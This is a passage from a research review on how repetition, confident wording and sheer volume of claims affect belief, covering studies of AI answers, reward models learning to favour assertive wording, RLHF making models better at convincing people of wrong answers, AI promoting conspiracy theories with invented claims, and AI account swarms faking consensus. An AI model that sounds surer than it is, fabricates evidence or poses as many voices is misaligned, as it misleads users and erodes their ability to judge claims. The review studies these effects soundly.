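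The shift towards "true" for familiar headlines was 1.03 in Sultan's model, almost as large as the 1.19 that separated true headlines from false ones in the main analysis. Familiarity may not have caused all of this shift, because participants weren't assigned headlines to see beforehand. People may say they have seen a headline because it sounds plausible, and they may have come across some of the stories along with good evidence for them. If familiarity did cause all of the shift, a reader familiar only with the false headlines would have hardly any discernment left. But the effect is much smaller in experiments that control exposure, which are a better guide to what repetition does.

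### What if the false side also sounds surer?

A campaign that repeats its claims more often may also state them more confidently and present them more clearly. In principle, each of these differences adds another term to the formula. If C is what a confident tone is worth, and c(T) and c(F) are the shares of true and false claims that people hear stated confidently, then

net discernment ≈ D + R × [p(T) − p(F)] + C × [c(T) − c(F)]

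There seems to be no pooled estimate of C comparable to the one for repetition. The experiments by Sah and colleagues measured how far people moved towards an adviser's guess about someone's weight, which can't easily be converted into a difference in truth ratings. If C were 0.3, for example, and false claims were repeated and stated with confidence while true claims were neither, the advantage of true news would fall from 1.12 to 0.45, and the chance that a true item gets the higher rating would fall to 62 percent. C would have to be 0.75, about twice the effect of repetition, to cancel the advantage completely.

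Clear print probably adds little, given the weak evidence that it changes belief. The quality of the writing may matter more. In experiments by Fay and colleagues, readers found GPT-3.5's messages more persuasive than those written by people, especially when the model was instructed to be truthful. A well-written false claim could therefore overcome some of the advantage of a clumsily written true one, although the experiments didn't compare the two.

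Adding these terms could also give the wrong total. If repetition works partly by making a claim easier to process, a claim that is already easy may gain less from it, and the sum would count some of the same effect twice. Confidence could increase belief more for a repeated claim than for a new one, or it could make listeners suspicious of a speaker who keeps insisting. An experiment would have to vary truth, repetition and confidence together to find out.

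### What does equal exposure protect?

A debate or hearing can give both sides the same number of chances to present each claim to the audience. The exposure gap is then zero and R drops out of the formula, so the organisers don't need to know how strongly repetition affects this audience or which side is right.

In the earlier example, people who check claims before repeating them repeated 40 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones. Equal exposure to true and false claims would remove that gap of 0.2, but lower discernment by only 0.07. Whoever controls how often an audience sees each claim, such as an editor, an advertiser or an AI system, could lower discernment by up to 0.37 by repeating only the false ones.

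Speakers given equal time can still give their claims unequal exposure. In ten minutes, one speaker can make ten separate points while the other repeats a single slogan ten times, and the slogan gets most of the benefit of repetition. A rule against this would require counting how often the audience hears each claim.

People may also arrive having heard one side far more often. Equal exposure from then on narrows the difference, because later repetitions add less than early ones. In the experiment in which Fazio and colleagues texted people trivia, each doubling of exposures added about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. Suppose someone has heard a false claim eight times and its true rival once. That is three doublings, or a head start of 0.75 points. After eight more exposures to each, the counts are 16 and 9, and the head start is down to about 0.2 points. (This assumes that the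 old exposures haven't faded and that the same curve holds outside that experiment.)

The effect of repetition cancels out when people choose between two claims they have heard equally often, but not when they judge one claim on its own. Participants in Pfänder and Altay's studies doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. If ratings follow bell curves and people answer "true" whenever their rating is above the midpoint, the pooled figures imply that they would accept about 66 percent of true items and 24 percent of false ones. Repeating everything once, with an R of 0.37, would raise those figures to 78 and 36 percent. The share of correct answers would stay at about 71 percent, but people would make fewer mistakes about true items and more about false ones. This matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as when a jury decides whether to convict.

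That calculation may exaggerate the change. Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, cite an experiment in which fluency had a reliable effect only when people saw easy and hard statements together. If an audience has heard every claim equally often, none stands out as familiar, and belief may hardly rise. Ye and colleagues found only five results from experiments in which some people judged repeated statements and others judged new ones, which is too few to tell whether this happens.

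A procedure may also reduce R itself. When Lin and colleagues asked people to rate headlines for accuracy rather than interest when they first saw them, repetition no longer raised belief in the false ones. This worked for moderators and the public in both countries, but participants gave the later ratings in the same session, and other experiments suggest that the protection fades within days.

Neither measure helps a true claim whose content gives it no advantage over a false one. For claims like those in the students' videos, where D is about 0.1, perfectly equal exposure gives the true claim a 53 percent chance of being rated higher. People judging such claims need something they can check, such as a document or a witness they have reason to trust.

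## Does a confident or fluent AI answer persuade people when it is wrong?

People often ask chatbots about things they can't easily check, so they have to judge an answer partly by how it is written. Chatbots can write confidently whether or not the facts are right. Confident wording makes people think an AI answer is more likely to be correct, and this probably applies to wrong answers too. But a plain statement can persuade people at least as well as an emphatic one.

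### Can people tell when an AI answer is wrong?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to judge answers from three models. In the first experiment, 122 of them each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice exam questions or trivia.

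A model also assigns its own probability to an answer, which users don't normally see. The researchers compared the two by asking how often a right answer gets a higher probability than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50 percent:

| Model | People reading the explanation | The model's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 75% |
| PaLM 2 | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 78% |

For true and false news, the pooled figure was about 79 percent. If ratings follow bell curves, 59 percent corresponds to a d of about 0.32, compared with 1.12 for news. Part of this difference comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. Most participants also had no expertise in the exam subjects.

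Participants mostly went along with the AI. On the multiple-choice questions, 82 percent of their own answers matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. So deferring to it was reasonable for people who knew so little about the subject.

When the content does this little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, tone could matter a great deal. In the formula for net discernment, a confident tone with an effect of 0.32 would cancel the whole advantage of right answers if it appeared only in wrong ones.

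### Does sounding sure make an answer more convincing?

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of varying length that sounded "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. Across participants, each question appeared in every style, so both right and wrong answers were sometimes worded confidently. For all three models, the 179 participants thought an answer was more likely to be right when it sounded surer.

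Tone may not explain the whole effect, because some of the unsure explanations also gave reasons for doubt. The researchers reported one combined effect for right and wrong answers, so we don't know whether a confident tone helped both equally.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI answers changed people's beliefs. The 304 participants rated factual claims and controversial opinions from 0 to 100, reading an AI response to each one before rating it again. They couldn't choose 50, so they always had to take a side.

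The responses came in six versions. A low-detail response had one source and one key fact, and a high-detail response had at least two of each, plus statistics. Either kind could be hedged with words like "might", neutral, or emphatic, with words like "undoubtedly". The researchers measured movement as

belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

where a is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who goes from 40 to 65 after a supportive response has a shift of 25. The averages for each tone were:

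| Tone | Belief shift | How much people said the AI influenced them (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 61.9 |

Detailed answers in a neutral tone moved people the most. A neutral tone roughly doubled the odds that people would change sides compared with a hedged one, and extra detail multiplied those odds by about 2.4. Emphatic answers moved people's ratings more than hedged answers did, but did not reliably make people more likely to change sides.

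Wu and colleagues suggest that sounding too confident makes an answer less persuasive. This fits Palmeira and Heath's finding that some people take high confidence as a sign of incompetence. But the neutral answers were the model's ordinary output, while the researchers had the model add phrases such as "I can confidently say" to the others, which may have made them sound unnatural.

The study's main limit is that the AI was always right in the fact-checking task. Participants' accuracy rose from 63 to 80 percent after they read its answers, so those it persuaded became better informed. The study shows how tone affects persuasion, but not whether people move as far towards confident wrong answers as towards confident right ones. The opinion task can't show this either, since it had no right answers.

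In 19 percent of cases, people's ratings moved away from the AI's position, partly because they had misread which side it was on. When the researchers measured movement against what participants thought the AI had said, the figure fell to 12 percent.

There is some direct evidence that wrong AI explanations persuade people. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations, which presented false claims as true or true claims as false, changed people's beliefs more than accurate ones did. The study did not compare explanations by how sure they sounded.

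### Does a confident tone hide mistakes?

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the tone of an AI's reasoning separately from its quality. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short text, an AI verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They then changed a few words to make the reasoning sound hedged, neutral or confident.

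Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7:

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 50 percent of people reported an error when the reasoning had a hedged tone, 47 percent when the tone was neutral and 41 percent when it was confident. These figures seem to include people who read sound reasoning, since an average of about 58 percent reported an error across the three kinds of flawed reasoning. A confident tone may therefore have made people less inclined to report an error, whether or not there was one. But the drop was largest for reasoning with a missing step, so confident wording probably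 keeps people from noticing some real flaws.

The tone made no reliable difference to agreement or trust. Even if a confident tone hides errors, we should expect it to raise average agreement only slightly. People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict 0.78 points more than people who caught it, so if confident wording makes ten more people in every hundred miss a flaw, average agreement should rise by about 0.08 points. Agreement was 0.08 points higher with a confident tone than with a hedged one, which is far too small to detect in a study of this size.

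This calculation is rough because the people who missed flaws may have been more agreeable to begin with. The study also used moral verdicts, which have no clear right answer. It shows that confident wording can make people less critical of an argument, but not that it makes them believe a false conclusion.

### How often are confident answers wrong?

A confident tone would be a useful cue if models used it mainly when they were right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested three models from 2024 on almost 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages. The prompts asked the models to include a phrase expressing how certain they were, and human annotators or a classifier trained on their judgments sorted these phrases into weak, moderate and strong. The English results were:

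| Model | Wrong answers overall | Wrong answers among strongly worded ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 38% |

Strong wording from GPT-4o was some evidence that the answer was right, but from the two Llama models it was almost no evidence. A reader who has learned to trust one chatbot's confident answers could therefore be misled by another's. GPT-4o was also less reliable in other languages. Across all five languages, about 15 percent of its strongly worded answers were wrong, and in Mandarin 18 percent were.

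Rathi and colleagues tested how people respond to such phrases with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw very hard geography questions, each with only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on strongly worded answers about 65 percent of the time.

The researchers then estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying two rates:

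risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on

For GPT-4o in English, this gives 0.113 × 0.663, or about 7.5 percent. For the smaller Llama model it gives about 25 percent.

The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. Participants in this experiment could not tell the two apart because they never saw the answers. Someone who could read the whole answer would probably reject some of the errors, but the evidence from Steyvers and colleagues suggests that people without expertise might not reject many.

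People relied even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", than on emphatic ones. Neutral answers also worked best in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Earlier research cited by Rathi and colleagues found that models rarely state how sure they are unless asked. A chatbot's ordinary tone is therefore enough to persuade people of a wrong answer, even without words like "undoubtedly".

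### Does polished writing persuade by itself?

The experiments above don't show whether being easy to read makes an AI answer more convincing. Wu and colleagues changed tone and detail, Park and colleagues changed a few words that signalled certainty, and Rathi and colleagues showed participants only opening phrases. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to write two versions of a wrong answer with the same claims, tone and length, but make one harder to read.

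The closest evidence comes from the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which varied the length of explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People thought answers with longer explanations were more likely to be right, but the extra text didn't help them tell right from wrong. They rated a right answer higher than a wrong one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with the shortest versions, which was not a reliable difference.

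So length appears to make an explanation more convincing whether or not it is true, at least to people who can't evaluate it. This may not be an effect of fluency, because a long explanation isn't necessarily easier to read than a short one, and people may take length as a sign of effort or knowledge. The experiments by Fay and colleagues don't isolate fluency either, because GPT-3.5's messages also differed from people's in content. The evidence that clear print affects belief is weak too, so we shouldn't assume that fluent writing alone makes a false answer convincing.

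### How often do current models guess?

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones get many more questions right. But they still differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Models lose points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The test originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

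The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis defines it as

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The table combines figures for late October from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with figures for mid-November from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

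| Model | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the rest, or about 5 percent of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had an overall score of 48. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the published figures for both Gemini models, Opus got about 65 percent right and 17 percent wrong. On that assumption, Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but about 21 percent of the answers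 it got either right or wrong were wrong, compared with about 7 percent for Carbon.

How often a model guesses is also different from how sure it sounds. A model that writes "It may be Osorno, but I'm not certain" has guessed, and the test counts the answer as wrong if it is a different city. Another model might decline most questions it can't answer but state its few mistakes with complete confidence. The guessing rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. To know how persuasive those answers are, we would also need to know how the model words them.

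### How can training reward a confident tone?

Training can make a model sound too sure even if nobody wants it to mislead people. Developers often show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer assertive answers, the reward model will learn that preference.

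Reward models commonly use the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score of an answer. Suppose that raters choose the more assertive of two equally accurate answers 60 percent of the time. To predict this, the reward model must score assertive wording about 0.41 higher. Suppose also that when two answers sound equally sure, raters choose the right one 80 percent of the time on easy questions and 55 percent on hard ones. Being right is then worth about 1.39 on easy questions but only 0.20 on hard ones.

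If one answer is right but hedged and the other is wrong but assertive, the formula predicts that

- on easy questions, raters choose the right answer 73 percent of the time
- on hard questions, they choose it only 45 percent of the time.

On hard questions, the reward model therefore gives a higher score to the wrong answer that sounds confident. Sounding sure is also easier to learn than being right, because a chatbot can get the extra 0.41 on every answer by changing a few words but can't always find the correct fact.

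Training can also turn a mild preference into a strong tendency. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the original model. If training fully balances the reward against this penalty, it multiplies the odds of assertive wording by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a model that originally sounded assertive half the time would do so about 98 percent of the time. Real training rarely reaches this balance and rewards many other things, but the example shows why a model trained on a 60 percent preference for assertive wording may use it much more than 60 percent of the time.

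Early experiments supported parts of this account. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that an answer's assertiveness skewed raters' estimates of how many factual errors it contained. It also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes to check models' answers to reading and programming questions. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but didn't make the answers more accurate. The study concerns persuasive answers in general, so it doesn't show that a confident tone was responsible.

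Steyvers and colleagues offer the effect of human preferences only as a hypothesis, and other parts of training may also contribute. They suggest that once a model has written an answer, it continues with text that is likely to follow, such as an explanation of why the answer is right. If so, a model could write overconfident explanations even if no rater had ever preferred them.

Newer models still use a lot of confident language. Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found words such as "definitely" in roughly 35 to 50 percent of the outputs and hedges such as "might" in 24 to 48 percent. Two of their three prompts explicitly asked for a level of certainty, so these figures don't describe ordinary conversation. They also didn't compare models before and after training on human preferences, so the study can't show whether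 that training still makes models more assertive.

### What would make the wording more trustworthy?

Developers can discourage guessing by changing how they score answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on a set of factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. A developer who looks only at the share of right answers will prefer o4-mini, although it made almost three times as many errors.

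Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns nothing. A model with a probability p of being right gains from answering only if

p > k / (1 + k)

If k is 0, the model does best by always guessing. If k is 1, it should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and the two models score −51 and −4. If k is 3, it should answer only when it is at least 75 percent sure.

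Guessing rates can fall quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But the later GPT-6.2 models guess slightly more often, and Google's rates are much lower, so developers have some choice about how much their models guess.

Penalizing wrong answers doesn't correct how confidently a model words the answers it still gives. A model that is 55 percent sure scores the same whether it writes "It's Osorno" or "It's probably Osorno". To reward the second version, developers would have to score the confidence an answer expresses. The squared penalty that exposed the overconfident stock forecaster would work here too, because under it a source scores best on average by stating its true probability.

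Steyvers and colleagues tested what would happen if a model's wording matched the probability it gave its answer. They selected cases from their second experiment in which a model had used unsure wording for low-probability answers and sure wording for high-probability ones. In these cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, this was a selection from existing data, and in ordinary use a mismatch can mislead people even if they don't know about it.

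Better wording didn't make people's own answers more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one. Outside the experiment they could have looked it up, and hedging does seem to encourage this. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people were more likely to check an answer themselves if the AI sounded unsure, and one by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers.

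The same hedge can mean different things in different languages. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o hedged 59 percent of its Japanese answers, far more than its English ones. But hedging is more common in Japanese, and the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Wording that leads English speakers to trust a chatbot the right amount could therefore still lead Japanese speakers to trust it too much.

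## Can AI persuaders use repetition, volume and apparent agreement at scale?

Most of the models in the experiments on wording were only answering questions. When researchers instruct a model to change people's minds, it succeeds mainly by making many factual claims, and it doesn't have to repeat them or sound especially sure. It is much less clear whether an AI system could also persuade people by repeating claims for weeks or by posing as a crowd, because most of the evidence comes from single conversations and simulations.

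### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

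The models followed one of eight instructions. Those told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those given the basic instruction, and giving the model information about the person added only about 0.4 points.

The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But instructions that made a model produce more claims also made it less accurate. When told to use facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

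The researchers estimate that a model using the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average setting produced 5.6 claims per conversation, 16 percent of them inaccurate. The most persuasive combination would therefore produce six to seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average setting.

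The inaccuracy may be a side effect of producing so many claims, since a model that must keep supplying facts may run out of true ones that support its case. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Why did AI beat expert debaters?

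In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with several groups of human persuaders. The participants chatted by text about British policy and weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The average shifts in opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, were:

| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
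|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters were well placed to succeed. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, they chose the issues, and they could win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at different points in their own conversations.

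The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The additional 25 claims were associated with 4.2 more points of persuasion, or about 0.17 points each. This is roughly half the figure from the 2025 experiments, which suggests that later claims add less than early ones. But the limited AI was also slower and briefer, so the difference in persuasion may not be due to the claims alone.

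Confident wording doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and taking both into account did not reduce its lead. It stood out from the debaters because it could say more in a few minutes.

### How persuasive is an AI without evidence?

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) gives the closest estimate of the effect of rhetoric alone. It reports two experiments with a total of 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with an AI that argued against it.

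In the first experiment, the normal AI lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers told another version to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, and it lowered belief by only 3.8 points. This version still said the theory was false, but then relied mostly on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

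Even the 3.8-point drop may overstate the effect of rhetoric. The first experiment had no control group, but in the second, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked with an AI about something unrelated. Subtracting this from both figures leaves a drop of 2.4 points without evidence and 9.5 with it, so rhetoric accounted for about a quarter of the total. Some of the 2.4 points could also come from people trusting the AI's verdict.

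However, these participants were strongly committed to their theories, with an average initial belief of about 82. Stories and emotional appeals alone might work better when an AI is telling people what they already half believe. The estimate is for debunking and may not hold for promoting a false claim.

The researchers also told one version of the AI to be brief. It used about half as many words as the normal version and a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), but lowered belief by 13.8 points. If each claim had added 0.3 points, as in the political experiments, the brief version would have lowered belief by about 2.6 points less than the normal one. After adjusting for initial belief, it lowered belief by 2.7 points more, with a margin of error from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more.

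This comparison is rough, because political opinions and conspiracy beliefs may respond differently to each claim, but it suggests that the number of claims isn't all that matters. When told to be brief, the AI mostly kept its facts and cut the friendly remarks, so it may also have kept its best arguments. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's theory had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation.

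### Do people respond to evidence or to an impression of evidence?

If people weigh an AI's evidence well, the AI should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth than when it argues against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI then argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

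In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference was not reliable. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results. People also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger, and said that they had learned more from them. So when the AI is free to lie, a conversation full of claims comes close to being a truth-insensitive route. (It wasn't quite symmetrical, since 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, and only 7 percent when it argued for it.)

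The researchers then told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. In about 15 percent of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. The accuracy rule made it less persuasive even when it did promote the theory. Truth gained an advantage because the AI was restricted, even though the audience was no better at spotting falsehoods.

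People in the experiments with debaters were also poor at detecting inaccurate claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

A false claim can work as evidence for someone who believes it, so people don't respond only to an impression of evidence. If an AI invents a laboratory report about chemicals in aircraft trails, a reader who believes the report exists has a sensible reason to take the chemtrail theory more seriously. The reader's mistake is to accept the report, which may be impossible to check during the conversation. Someone who is impressed only by the length of a list makes a different mistake, because even true items may have nothing to do with the conclusion.

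Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little support, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

An experiment could test whether people respond to the content of the claims or to the impression they give. It would keep the length and number of claims the same and vary whether they support the conclusion. AI systems already make many claims that don't. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, nearly a quarter were statements such as "Parkland Hospital is the same hospital where Kennedy and later Oswald were taken," which doesn't help to settle who shot Kennedy. If twelve claims like this persuaded as well as twelve relevant ones, people would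 be responding to the impression. If they persuaded no better than stories, the content would matter.

In a further condition, the AI could make four relevant claims three times each, in different words. Comparing this with twelve different relevant claims would show whether an AI needs new claims to persuade people or can rely on repetition. None of the studies of AI conversations described here makes this comparison.

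After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started, as we would expect if people's new beliefs depended on those claims. This is only a partial test, because the correction was also a persuasive conversation full of facts and may have worked in the same way as the first conversation.

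### What would repetition over days or weeks add?

The effect of one conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. In the study with debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Someone who wanted to keep people persuaded would therefore have to talk to them again. Suppose that each monthly conversation adds the same effect E, and that a share r of the accumulated effect survives each month. Just after each conversation, the total approaches

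E / (1 − r)

With r at 0.4, this is about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. The total could be higher, because persuasion seems to fade more slowly after the first month. If 40 percent of the effect remained from each month to the next, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but the follow-up found about 14 percent. The total could also be lower, because a second conversation that covers the same material will probably add less than the first.

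None of these studies had an AI repeat the same claims to the same people over several days. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

A few studies come close to testing whether repetition by an AI changes belief. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults who each talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. After each session, they reported how much their opinion had changed. Since everyone kept the same topic, the design doesn't compare repeated claims with new ones. Most of the 2,644 people who registered dropped out or gave incomplete data, so those who remained may have been unusually interested.

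*Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people rated a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it over successive sessions. This might make its later claims more persuasive, since repetition seems to work better for sources people trust, but the study didn't test repeated claims. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations changed people's moral judgments for at least two weeks, and the effect grew during that time. This is evidence that one conversation can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show whether repeating the conversation would increase that effect.

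The best indication of what repetition could do is still the 15-day experiment with trivia sent by text message, in which belief in the statements kept rising through 16 viewings. A simple program could send short statements like these, so a campaign wouldn't need advanced AI to repeat them. A language model would mainly help by varying the messages and answering replies.

Varied wording probably won't make a claim more believable by itself, since three differently worded headlines raised belief no more than three identical ones. But it helps a campaign by hiding the repetition. People may become suspicious when they notice that someone keeps repeating a claim, and platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike. A campaign that avoids both problems can keep repeating its claims for longer.

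### Do many AI voices persuade more than one?

AI can also make one person's claim seem to come from many people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a "swarm" as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. These accounts adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. The researchers worry that a swarm could create a false consensus, because people learn from what others seem to believe.

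Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people discuss a factual question and a question of values in a group chat with three AI agents. In one group, all three agents disagreed with the participant from the start. In another, only one disagreed. In the third, one disagreed at first and the other two later joined it.

On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents disagreed with them. The difference from the group whose agents changed sides was 0.68 to 1.06 standardized units, depending on the stage of the conversation. These figures count movement in either direction, so they include people who moved away from the agents' position. People facing three opponents also read more opposing messages than people facing one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of agreement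 among the agents from the effect of reading more arguments.

Some participants resisted. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often inferred that the agents were working together and held their original opinion more firmly. Others grew suspicious when an agent changed sides without explaining why.

An AI agent that appears to change its mind can also help persuade people. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants listened to persuasive arguments alongside a second AI agent, and became more willing to accept the arguments when they saw that agent accept them. When it held out until the end, their attitudes to eating habits changed less than a control group's. The effect of adding an agent therefore depends on what it appears to believe.

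Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members were paired at random and described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. At the end, the researchers measured how similar the whole group's descriptions had become, where 1 would mean that they were identical in meaning:

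| AI agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 3 of 24 | 0.75 |
| 8 of 24 | 0.53 |
| 12 of 24 | 0.59 |
| 18 of 24 | 0.73 |

A few AI agents in a group helped people agree on their own descriptions. At intermediate numbers, the people and the agents favored different descriptions. With 18 agents, the group agreed again, but on the agents' descriptions. People in groups with few agents settled on pictures such as a sitting rabbit, while the mostly AI groups listed triangles and squares.

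The agents had this influence partly because their first descriptions were much more alike than people's, since they all ran on the same model. They also changed their descriptions less over time than people did. Their agreement would look independent to a person who met them one at a time.

People were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. This reluctance disappeared in the groups with 18 agents, even though people there agreed less with the final description. But those groups had only six human members each, so this result is uncertain.

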